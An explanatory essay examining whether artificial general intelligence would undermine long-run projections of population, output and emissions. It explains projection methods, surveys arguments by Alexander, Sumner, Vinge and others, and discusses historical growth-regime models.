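# Whether AGI would make long-run population, economic and climate projections obsolete

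## How long-run projections are made and what AGI means

Governments, United Nations agencies and research institutes publish projections of world population, economic output and greenhouse gas emissions to 2050, 2100 and sometimes beyond. Pension authorities, city planners, energy companies and climate negotiators use them. The forecasters mostly assume that past patterns will continue, such as how fast birth rates fall, how fast output per worker grows, and how much energy an economy uses per dollar of output.

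Some writers hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, would break those relations well before 2100, so long-run projections give little information about the century they cover. Others reply that AI will fit the old trends, that some quantities change too slowly for AI to affect them much, or that the projections remain useful even if AGI is likely. Judging between these views requires knowing how the projections are made and which of their inputs AGI could change.

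### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, and its author does not claim that they will. A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with or without probabilities. A scenario is one of several internally consistent futures, usually presented without a probability.

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traced the distinction between projections and forecasts to the 1940s. P.K. Whelpton, the American pioneer of the work, had called his numbers "estimates", and nobody objected until the birth rate rose unexpectedly and the official figures proved badly wrong. Demand was too strong for the statistical agencies to stop publishing, but they also could not let the public conclude that all their statistics were this unreliable. According to Keyfitz,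 someone then thought of calling the numbers projections, which work out the consequences of a set of assumptions without claiming that the assumptions will hold. Users still read them as forecasts, reasonably assuming that a census office would not publish numbers it thought unusable. Keyfitz called the distinction a valuable fiction because it protected the agency and still gave people the numbers they needed.

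In 1982 the US Census Bureau still strictly maintained that its projections were not forecasts, while the UN had largely stopped making that claim and described its central figures as the trends that seemed "more likely to occur". The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) now gives an 80 percent probability that world population will peak this century, which makes it a forecast by the definitions above, whatever the UN calls it. Commentators still use the old disclaimer, and Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) presents the same numbers as "projections, not predictions".

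AGI could make a pure projection obsolete only by making its assumptions irrelevant, because the arithmetic from assumptions to result would still be correct. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so AGI could make it wrong. This has practical consequences because most people use the published figures as forecasts.

Keyfitz thought forecasting was impossible because everything is connected. The number of Americans in 2000, for example, depended on the economy, the environment and foreign demand for American goods. But he also thought forecasting was unavoidable, because nobody can act purposefully without some picture of the world in which the action will take effect. In 1984 he wrote that demographers essentially know the population for the next five years and have no chance of knowing it for the 22nd century, and that the real problem is the period in between. He also noted that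 faster change makes the future harder to predict and increases the need to know it.

### The cohort-component method

Almost all serious population figures come from one procedure. *Don't Panic*, a briefing by eight demographers including Stevenson and Clark, describes it. The demographer starts with a count of people by age, usually from a census. She applies a death rate to each age group and moves the survivors into the next one. She then applies birth rates to the women of childbearing age to get the new youngest group, and adds or subtracts migrants. The result becomes the starting population for the next round, so a fifty-year projection in one-year steps takes fifty rounds.

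A toy version needs only three age groups and one 25-year step. In an invented country of 100 million people, 95 percent of those under 25 survive the step, as do 90 percent of those aged 25 to 49 and 40 percent of those aged 50 and over. Women make up half of the middle group. Each has two children during the step, and 95 percent of those children are alive at the end of it. Two million migrants also arrive, and all of them are in the middle group when the step ends.

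| Age group | Start (millions) | Calculation | After 25 years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 40 | 15 million women × 2 children × 0.95 | 28.5 |
| 25–49 | 30 | 40 × 0.95, plus 2 migrants | 40 |
| 50 and over | 30 | 30 × 0.90, plus 30 × 0.40 | 39 |
| Total | 100 | | 107.5 |

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held through her life. In this country it is 2, slightly below the 2.1 or so that keeps a population constant, but the population still grows. Migrants account for 2 million of the increase, and the other 5.5 million come from population momentum, the growth (or decline) already built into the age structure. The next round starts with 20 million women in the middle group instead of 15 million, so births rise from 30 to 40 million even though the fertility rate is unchanged. Momentum can be much larger in real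 countries. Keyfitz calculated that some developing countries of his day would still grow by 70 percent over the following half century even if every couple immediately dropped to replacement-level fertility.

The example also shows which results depend on which assumptions. Apart from the migrants, all of the 79 million people over 25 at the end were alive at the start. Lowering fertility to one child per woman reduces the total to about 93 million but does not change the number of people over 25. An error in projected births takes a couple of decades to affect the workforce. Death rates affect everyone immediately. If 80 percent of the over-50s survived the step instead of 40 percent, the country would have 12 million more people at the end.

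This arithmetic is undisputed, but choosing the rates is difficult. Demographers start from current rates and recent trends. Stevenson and her co-authors acknowledge that this often restricts them to "forecasting a future that's a lot like the present", and that errors in the rates compound with every round (American projections from 1946 all missed the baby boom).

The UN Population Division runs the same procedure for 237 countries and areas, by sex and single year of age, in one-year steps up to the start of 2101. It uses statistical models of fertility, mortality and, since 2024, migration to generate several thousand possible paths instead of making one guess per rate. The medium scenario, which newspapers quote, corresponds to the mean of those paths, and their spread determines the prediction intervals. According to UN DESA, the division's parent department, the future trend in a given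 year should lie inside the 95 percent interval with a probability of 95 percent. The demographers fit these models to the historical record, so the intervals reflect the kind of variation found in that record and do not widen to account for developments without precedent in it.

### What the UN projects

World population was 8.2 billion in 2024. The 2024 revision projects that it will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The revision puts the probability of a peak within the century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Global fertility fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, when more than half of all countries were below 2.1. The population had peaked before 2024 in 63 countries and areas, which held 28 percent of the world's people.

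The projected total keeps rising for another sixty years mostly because of population momentum. The UN Population Division attributes 79 percent of the increase through 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. Its mortality assumptions are modest. Life expectancy at birth rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, to 73.3, and the UN projects a further gain of about four years, to 77.4, by 2054.

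The UN's population projections have changed considerably for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2019 revision projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. The 2022 revision was the first to project a peak this century, at 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 revision moved the peak to 2084, according to Our World in Data. The United Nations (2024) projects a population in 2100 that is 700 million, or 6 percent, smaller than it projected ten years earlier.

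The UN normally revises its figures every two years, so a new edition was due in 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The UN Population Division's website lists publications up to June 2026 and still presents the 2024 edition as the flagship. *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), a July report in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, still gives 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s as the current UN figure.

Other researchers think the UN's projection is far too high. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project that the population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. A Chinese news report on their work, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), attributes the gap to the spread of low fertility to poor and less educated populations, whose higher birth rates had long offset low ones in rich countries. The two economists found fertility still trending downward in 219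 countries and territories, with no clear sign of long-term stabilisation in any of them. Neither projection accounts for AGI, yet the UN's peak is 1.3 billion people higher and nearly three decades later.

### From population to output to emissions

Other projections use population projections as inputs. The UN Population Division's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* covers more than 12,000 cities up to 2050, and its country totals match the medium variant of the UN's 2024 population projections. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), a press release from an energy consultancy, warns that energy demand would fall below long-term projections if the population peaked at 8.9 billion by 2053.

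For economic output the basic recipe is one multiplication:

output = number of workers × output per worker

Economists derive the number of workers from the population projection by assuming what share of each age group will have jobs. They project output per worker, or productivity, by assuming a growth rate, which has been steady in the leading economies. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that improving technology has raised workers' productivity by roughly 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Near-constant growth of output per person is one of the "Kaldor facts", regularities that Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957 and that economists have since built growth theory around. Modellers usually assume that poorer countries will grow faster while they catch up.

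Emissions take two more factors:

emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × CO₂ per unit of energy

Energy researchers call this the Kaya identity. It is true by definition, since the intermediate terms cancel, so a projection made with it depends entirely on the paths that a modeller chooses for the four factors. The table below carries the calculation as far as energy use, from 2024 to 2100. It uses the UN's projected population growth (8.2 to 10.2 billion) and, for illustration, a fall of 1.5 percent a year in energy per unit of output. Only the growth of output per person varies.

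| Growth of output per person | Output per person, 2100 (2024 = 1) | World output, 2100 | Energy use, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 percent a year | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 percent a year | 9.5 | 11.8 | 3.7 |

Population contributes a factor of 1.24 to every row. The choice between 1 and 3 percent productivity growth contributes a factor of more than four, and it determines whether the world in 2100 uses less energy than today or nearly four times as much. The productivity assumption is therefore the first thing to check when judging how far to trust a figure for output or energy in 2100.

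Climate researchers deal with this by using several scenarios. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five storylines of social and economic development to 2100, with figures for population, education, output and other variables. SSP1 is a shift towards sustainability, with low resource use and an early population peak. SSP2, the "middle of the road", continues historical patterns. SSP3 is a world of regional rivalry, slow growth and high fertility in poor countries. SSP4 has deep and lasting inequality within and between countries. SSP5 combines very fast growth with heavy use of fossil fuels. Researchers commonly use SSP2 as the baseline against which they compare a policy or a shock.

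Across four of the five storylines (all but SSP4), the largest projected population in 2100 is only 1.6 times the smallest, according to *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) from IIASA, the Austrian institute that hosts the SSP data. Samir KC, a demographer there, has extended those four projections to 2300, when they range from about a billion people to more than 15 billion, a ratio of 16. Small differences in assumed fertility produce this wider gap over the two additional centuries.

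The SSPs vary the speed of productivity growth, but each storyline keeps it on a smooth path, at rates that have twentieth-century precedents, and none of the five is premised on AGI. Steady productivity growth is therefore an explicit assumption in the output figures, enters the emissions figures through output per person, and is a tacit assumption in the population figures. The 1982 UN text that Keyfitz quoted based the central variant on past demographic trends and "expected social and economic progress", and today's models of falling fertility and mortality are based on decades in which such progress was normal.

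The chain also runs mostly one way, from population to output to emissions, with little feedback. Keyfitz defended this by arguing that the effect of economic activity on population was so poorly understood that any feedback would be lost in the noise of the other variables. This simplification is sensible while the economy changes slowly, but riskier if it changes quickly.

### AGI and transformative AI

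Trammell and Korinek define AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A system could meet this standard of capability before it had any effect on society. Transformative AI is AI of any design whose effect on society is comparable to or larger than that of the Industrial Revolution, so researchers can identify it only by observing that effect.

Their own definition of transformative AI is narrower and more useful for projections: AI that makes capital (machines, buildings, software) a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. At present the two are complements. A second excavator, for example, is of little use without a second driver. Labour is scarcer, so it limits output, and sustained growth has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. This is also why economists can project output by counting workers.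 If machines could drive the excavators and build more machines, investment alone would raise output, and the number of workers would no longer limit it.

AGI could exist without being transformative. An AI that matches every lawyer and engineer still cannot lay bricks or lift patients without capable robots, and Trammell and Korinek describe progress in robotics as slower. The machines could also be too expensive. They set out a model in which machines can do all human work, including physical work, but firms build them only once capital per worker passes a threshold. If capital earns a third of income, the threshold is half the price of a machine that replaces one worker. If that machine costs a million dollars, firms build none until the economy has $500,000 of capital per worker. Until then, growth continues as before even though the technology is available. Rising wages eventually carry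 the economy over the threshold in this model, though that could take a long time if the machines stay expensive.

The reverse is also possible, because the economic definition doesn't require generality. Specialised systems could take over most manufacturing, transport and laboratory work even if none of them came close to matching the full range of a skilled human's mental abilities.

The difference between the two terms matters because productivity figures depend on what firms deploy. A date for AGI is only the date when a capability arrives. Concluding from it that a projection will fail also requires assumptions about price, robots and the speed of adoption.

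## The argument that AGI makes projections obsolete

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) makes the claim most bluntly near the end of *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a blog post about birth rates. His "real argument" is that "2100 is not a real year" and that it's a mistake to think about it at all. He spends most of the post taking the projections at face value. In them, Japan falls from 125 million people to 70 million by 2100 and China from 1.4 billion to 800 million, but Germany and Brazil shrink only a little, and immigration keeps the United States and Britain growing. On those figures, he thinks underpopulation is a modest problem.

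Alexander expects a technological singularity before 2100, unless something else kills humanity first. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, followed by genetic engineering for intelligence if AI falls short, and he gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that neither will bring it about. Even 2050 was starting to seem unreal to him, and he did not enter a contest to predict it. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) later estimated a 50 percent chance by 2034, and a 75 percent chance by 2045, of an AI system that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

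The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, gets to a similar place with less confidence (he opens by admitting that he has little grasp of either subject). An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Sumner thinks rapid AI progress might create one for social trends, fertility included. He considers three scenarios:

- AI progress slows dramatically, for some reason that is hard to specify.
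- Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, stays out of reach for now, but people build billions of robots with human-level intelligence and automate almost all jobs.
- Superintelligence arrives and moves the world in a direction that Sumner says he cannot imagine.

The robot scenario is the most useful for judging projections, because it involves no superhuman minds. In this scenario, everyone could live like a billionaire and few people would work. Sumner has "absolutely no idea" what fertility would be under those conditions. New amusements might push it even lower, or technology might make bearing and raising children so cheap and pleasant that people without jobs would build their lives around large families.

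Sumner also distrusts fertility forecasts for reasons that predate AI. China's birth rate was plunging before the one-child policy began in 1980, then rose, and did not fall back to its 1980 level until 1993. The number of births held steady for the policy's last 15 years, rose a little in 2016 and 2017, after the policy ended, and then dropped steeply. Sumner stops short of saying that the policy did nothing. Births also depend on how many young women there are, and the large cohorts born in China in the 1960s reached childbearing age in the 1980s, which weakens his example. Still, if experts disagree in hindsight about how a 35-year policy aimed at births affected them, nobody should be confident about even the direction of AGI's effect.

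### Vinge's limit to prediction

The idea of a technological limit to prediction owes most to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge quotes Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He also quotes I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

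Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because each trial has to take place in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines with greater than human intelligence would run these trials faster still, and could build their own successors on an even shorter time scale. The resulting world would therefore differ from ours as radically as ours differs from that of the lower animals. Vinge called the transition "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology will do and kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

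Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve. His argument that extrapolation will fail therefore starts with an extrapolation, which is consistent as long as the trend only has to hold until superhuman intelligence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, pointed out that anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing hardware) beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts the strong form of Vinge's thesis. Someone who expects a singularity by mid-century and quotes an unconditional population figure for 2100 contradicts it in the same way.

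The strong form of the thesis holds that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning with chess. To predict where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* contains the standard reply, which is that someone who knows a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, though not how. A beginner has no idea what Deep Blue will play, but she can be fairly sure that she will lose. Japan's population is more like the result of a game than a single move, so the Deep Blue argument doesn't show that it is unpredictable. But the reply only helps someone who knows the goals, and nobody knows what goals, if any, a superintelligence would have for Japan's population.

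In replies to a group of critics in 1998, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. One of the critics, the economist Robin Hanson, wrote in *Singularity* (1998) that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally.

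The argument against projections requires only the milder claim, because a projection fails when the relations behind it change, whether or not humans could understand the new ones. Vinge cites an early forecaster who anticipated this. In 1969 the biologist Gunther Stent projected an end to progress and a long golden age, but he said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections.

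### Four premises

Neither Alexander nor Sumner sets the argument out in steps. It seems to need four premises:

1. AGI is likely to arrive within the period that the projection covers.
2. AGI would change the relations on which the projection rests, such as the link between labour and output or between income and births.
3. The projected quantity depends on those relations more than on slow processes already under way, such as the ageing of people now alive.
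4. The published projection does not already allow for the change.

If all four premises hold for a quantity, the published path is a poor guide to it. The argument has to be made separately for Japan's population, world output and the concentration of carbon dioxide, because the premises can hold for one and fail for another.

The premise about timing is too weak, because AGI that arrived in 2095 would fall within the projection period but barely change a figure for 2100. A rough calculation for Japan shows how much the date matters. A fall in population from 125 million to 70 million over the 78 years from 2022 is a decline of 0.74 percent a year. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI either stops the decline or doubles its rate.

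| AGI's effects begin in | Population in 2100 if the decline stops | Population in 2100 if the decline doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 102 million | 48 million |
| 2085 | 78 million | 63 million |

The argument depends on when AGI's effects begin, which could be well after the capability exists. Alexander's 90 to 95 percent is the probability of a singularity, not of AGI. He defines a singularity by how profoundly things change, so his figure covers both the arrival of the technology and the upheaval, and it counts genetic engineering as well as AI. Someone could accept his dates for AI and still think a singularity is much less likely than he does.

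Alexander and Sumner say least about the third premise, but it determines which projections AGI could make obsolete. Apart from immigrants, nearly everyone who will be older than 14 in Japan in 2040 is already alive. Barring a catastrophe or a dramatic change in death rates, AGI in 2030 would hardly alter the number of adults ten years later. By 2100, at current life expectancy, most of today's Japanese will be dead, and the total will depend mainly on births that haven't happened yet, so AGI in 2030 could make the projection for that year badly wrong.

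Published projections make no explicit allowance for AGI, but they are based on a historical record that includes electrification, antibiotics and computers. A modeller who assumes 2 percent productivity growth to 2100 is implicitly assuming more inventions on that scale. If AI turns out to be the next such invention, the projection already includes its effect. Alexander himself guesses that discoveries get harder to make, so that science needs about ten times as many researchers each century to keep its pace. If he is right and populations shrink, AI might be what keeps growth at the projected 2 percent.

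The four premises can also each be likely without making the conclusion likely. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. How much this weakens the argument depends on what "obsolete" means.

### Three meanings of "obsolete"

People who call a projection obsolete, such as Japan's projected population of 70 million, can mean that the number will be wrong, that it is too uncertain to be informative, or that it will be right but no longer matter.

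| Meaning | What it says about Japan in 2100 | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The population will be far from 70 million | All four premises, and a net effect in one direction |
| Uninformative | The population could be almost anything, so the figure of 70 million rules little out | All four premises, though a serious chance of each is enough |
| Irrelevant | The population may well be 70 million, but the expected consequences don't follow | AGI in time, and a change in what the number leads to |

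Anyone who calls the figure wrong is predicting that AGI's effects on births and deaths will leave the total well away from 70 million. Those effects could cancel out, for example if people had fewer children and lived much longer. Sumner makes no such prediction, since he thinks that fertility could rise or fall. Even a large error in 2100 wouldn't show that AGI had caused it, because forecasters who leave AGI out already disagree by more than a billion people about the world's peak population.

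Calling the figure uninformative is closer to what Sumner means, and to much of what Alexander means. This version can be made more exact. Suppose that demographers publish a 95 percent interval for Japan's population, and that it is accurate as long as AGI has no effect. Let q be the probability that AGI comes early enough to matter, and s the probability that the population lands inside the interval even so. Then

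true coverage = (1 − q) × 0.95 + q × s

If the probability of AGI (q) is 90 percent and the interval's chance of containing the truth given AGI (s) is 30 percent, the nominal 95 percent interval contains the truth only about 37 percent of the time. If s is 80 percent, because births respond slowly or the interval is wide anyway, coverage is still about 82 percent. For someone who gives AGI even odds but expects a large effect (s at 30 percent), coverage is about 63 percent. So a person who is nearly sure of AGI can reasonably trust the projection more than a person who is undecided about it. Most of the public argument is about q, but the projection's reliability depends at least as much on s, and therefore on whether AGI would change birth and death rates and how fast the population would respond.

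Century-long projections may carry little information even without AGI. In *The Future Has No Data*, Nils Gilman calls long-term demographic projections "ideological fictions", and his argument doesn't depend on AI. If he is right, these projections were never informative, so AGI cannot make them uninformative. Alexander illustrates the same weakness with a playful extrapolation in an appendix. The Amish, a religious community in the United States, double in number every twenty years. If that continued, by 2250 there would be 450 million of them, compared with 430 million ordinary Americans and 100 million Orthodox Jews. Gilman's criticism is much less convincing for projections of twenty or thirty years, which depend mostly on the population's existing age structure.

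Alexander falls back on the last meaning, irrelevance. Even if the new technologies fall short of a singularity, he expects them to be "big enough that it's not worth speculating about underpopulation", partly because he doubts that rich countries will be short of labour by 2100. On this view, demographers could be exactly right that Japan will have 70 million people, many of them old, but this would matter little because machines would do the work that younger people would have done.

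This claim does not need the third premise. Even if population changes as slowly as demographers say and AI has no effect on it, the number of people could become less important. The usual defence of population projections, that today's age structure settles much of the outcome, therefore does not answer the claim. The claim requires a change in how the number of people relates to whatever the reader of the projection cares about, and that depends on the reader. A pension authority wants to know how many workers will support each retired person, and AGI might make that ratio meaningless. A water company wants to know how many people will use water, and seventy million people need the same amount of drinking water whether or not they have jobs.

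### From "unpredictable" to "not worth thinking about"

Alexander says that the original definition of the singularity is a point of such profound change that it is "not worth speculating about what happens afterwards". Vinge's wording in 1993 was about models that people would have to discard. Whether those models will fail is a factual question, separate from whether thinking about the period is worth the time and money. Alexander's definition assumes that it isn't, so he never has to argue the point.

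Vinge (2007) later came close to the same step in the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, and that this makes long-term thinking "an impractical thing" in such a future. But he then allowed that the singularity might never come, in which case he thought plans reaching more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal, and he spent the rest of the talk on futures without one. Vinge (1998) had already considered that possibility in *Singularity*, a mailing-list message that listed cases "for planning purposes", the first of which was no singularity. When he ranked the outcomes by likelihood, failure to reach the singularity came second, behind a very fast take-off.

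Sumner accepts that forecasts cannot see past the arrival of AGI, but he does not conclude that projections are obsolete. He writes that American public finances are, by the usual measures, on an increasingly unsustainable path, and that AI-driven growth could rescue them. He still thinks governments should not set fiscal policy on the expectation that they will "win the lottery". He is uneasy about this position because many AI experts put the odds of such growth close to 100 percent, and some of the others expect human extinction, in which case the debt would not matter.

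Alexander and Sumner agree that the world past a certain point is nearly impossible to forecast, but they disagree about whether to plan for the case in which that point never comes. Alexander's conclusion about planning needs a premise he doesn't supply, roughly that no choice we can make now would do enough good, in the futures where the projection holds, to be worth the trouble.

Whether that is true depends on the choice. Suppose a reform costs C today and saves L if the projection comes true, which has probability p, and nothing otherwise. The reform is worth making when p × L is greater than C. If p is only 5 to 10 percent, the saving has to be more than ten to twenty times the cost. An expensive reform will usually fail that test, but a cheap one, such as a small and gradual rise in the retirement age, might pass. At even odds, the saving only has to be more than twice the cost. Alexander's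 probability therefore requires a much larger saving, but it doesn't show that no reform is worth making.

The calculation also assumes that money is equally valuable in every future, which is probably wrong. A country that raises its retirement age unnecessarily will hardly miss what it gave up if AGI makes everyone rich, whereas a country that waits for AGI that never comes will have a smaller workforce and a larger debt. This difference favours Sumner's caution, although it disappears if AI kills everyone.

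The step fails for another reason when applied to the world after AGI. Being unable to forecast a period justifies ignoring it only if nothing done today could affect it. In 1998 Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many smart people from thinking seriously past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a slow take-off, when people would still have time to act.

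Alexander is speaking partly for himself when he says he won't spend many "brain cycles" on an unlikely sliver of the future. That is reasonable enough for a blogger choosing what to worry about, but a pension authority has to set a contribution rate every year. Any rate it chooses, including last year's, relies on an assumption about how many workers and pensioners there will be.

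## What would count as a change of regime

A regime change is a change in the relations between variables, so that a model fitted to earlier data no longer applies. The argument that AGI would make long-run projections obsolete depends on AGI causing such a change. Most upheavals leave the old relations intact, although people call almost any upheaval a regime change.

Suppose a forecaster projects output with this equation, in percent per year:

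growth of output = a + b × growth of the workforce + e

In this equation, b is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more workers, a is the percentage growth in output with a constant workforce, and e is the growth in a given year that the other terms don't explain. If a = 2, b = 1, e = 0 and the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by 3 percent a year. Several things could make output grow faster or slower than that.

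| Event | What changes | Output after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | – | 1.81 |
| Shock: a recession, then full recovery | e, down and then up again | 1.81 |
| Shift in level: a war permanently removes 5 percent of output | e, once | 1.72 |
| Faster trend: the workforce grows by 2 percent a year | an input | 2.19 |
| Regime change: machines replace workers, so a rises to 6 and b falls to 0 | the coefficients | 3.21 |

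The test for a change of regime is whether the old model still fails when given the right inputs. A forecaster who knew the future size of the workforce would have predicted the faster trend correctly, but in the regime change her forecast would still have been 1.81.

Whether a change counts as a change of regime depends on the forecaster's model. If her equation had included a term for machines that replace workers, she could have treated the change in the last row as a faster trend too.

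### The Lucas critique

In a 1976 paper on how economists evaluate policies, the economist Robert Lucas gave the standard reason for expecting coefficients to change. Postwar data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could raise employment by letting prices rise. But workers had agreed to their wages expecting low inflation. Once they came to expect high inflation, they asked for higher wages, and the extra jobs disappeared. The coefficient relating inflation to unemployment had described how people behaved when they expected low inflation, and the policy changed what they expected.

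The link between higher incomes and fewer births may also change. Demographers observed it in decades when people mostly became richer through schooling and paid work, so parents gave up more earnings when they spent time on children. If income came from machines and few people had jobs, the link could weaken or reverse, which is why Sumner would not guess even the direction.

The critique shows only that a fitted relation can fail. It also barely applies to relations that don't depend on people's choices. For example, a woman who is 30 in 2026 will be 54 in 2050, if she is alive, however AI changes the economy.

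### Growth regimes in the past

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived accelerating growth from two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use the invention, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The second comes from Malthus. Better technology feeds more people, and population rises until income per person is back where it was. Together they give

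growth rate of population = k × population

where k is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. In Kremer's model each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite on a finite date.

Kremer's figures roughly follow this pattern until the middle of the twentieth century. In the year 1 the world had 170 million people, growing by 0.06 percent a year. In 1750 it had 720 million, growing by 0.45 percent, and in 1960 it had 3.0 billion, growing by 2.0 percent. Then the growth rate stopped rising. Kremer explains this with a more general version of the model in which people have fewer children once their incomes are high enough.

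The least controversial regime change in the record is the shift in how technology affected population and living standards. Ashraf and Galor found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology raised population density but had no significant effect on living standards. In the twentieth century, higher output went mostly into living standards, and births fell.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson fitted world output over two million years with a few successive modes of growth, each with its own fixed doubling time. His preferred version has three modes.

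| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it. If a further mode repeated the pattern, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Another version of Hanson's abstract gives a doubling time of days, and his simpler model gives a range from under three weeks to four years. With so few past transitions, nobody can estimate the size of the next one well. The industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years also implies growth of nearly 12 percent a year, but output was actually doubling about every 15 years. Hanson attributed the difference to a slow transition that was still under way. If so, growth should have sped up after 2000, but the next doubling took about 19 years.

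The most careful statistical work is by David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted world output since 10,000 BCE with an equation that amounts to

growth rate = s × (output)^B + d + random shocks

where s measures how much output people reinvest and d allows for depreciation. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the main term by 46 percent. Starting from output in 2019, the equation sends output to infinity in a median year of 2047.

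Roodman reads the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. He thinks the economy could grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion ended with output falling to zero. He also concedes that his theoretical model holds reinvestment rates fixed and doesn't include people who foresee what is coming and adjust. The Lucas critique therefore applies to predictions of explosive growth as well as to predictions of steady growth.

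The forecast date has also moved later. In *1960*, a blog post on the same pattern, Scott Alexander wrote that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have projected the trend to reach infinity around the early 21st century. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median predicted year of the explosion was 2031. With data up to 2019, it was 2047.

Roodman (2020) tested the equation in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* by fitting it to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the equation each time with the newer data. Output since 1990 has been well below the median. The results for 1820 to 1913 are good evidence that the nineteenth century broke with earlier growth, because they come from the model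 most favourable to a single smooth acceleration.

If Roodman's equation is right, explosive growth from AI would be the resumption of an old trend. It would still be a regime change for anyone who assumes 2 percent productivity growth to 2100, and their projection would fail. The dispute over whether growth historically accelerated smoothly or in stages matters mainly for how likely such an event is. Recent steady growth is the anomaly that needs explaining if the acceleration was smooth. If it came in stages, there have already been two or three jumps, and *A note on historical economic growth* raises the question of whether there could be another.

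### How far to trust the old numbers

All this work depends on poor estimates of ancient population. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examined the usual source, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones that both Kremer and Roodman used. For most countries, its figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. The atlas gives 35 percent of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted better on the rising curve that "everyone agrees" describes population growth. If a model of accelerating growth fits such data, the fit partly reflects what they assumed.

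The output figures involve further guesswork. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman multiplied population by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Between that date and the year 1, and between later benchmarks up to 1500, he assumed that income per person rose in step with population.

An error in a single population estimate can reverse the pattern. On Kremer's figures, population grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.061 percent from then to 1500, so growth accelerated. If the world had 255 million people in the year 1 instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and growth slowed. Roodman tested the effect of errors by scaling his figures up and down, the oldest by a factor of 2.7, and the explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he scaled them all in the same direction, so the test does not show the effect of an error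 in the year 1 figure alone.

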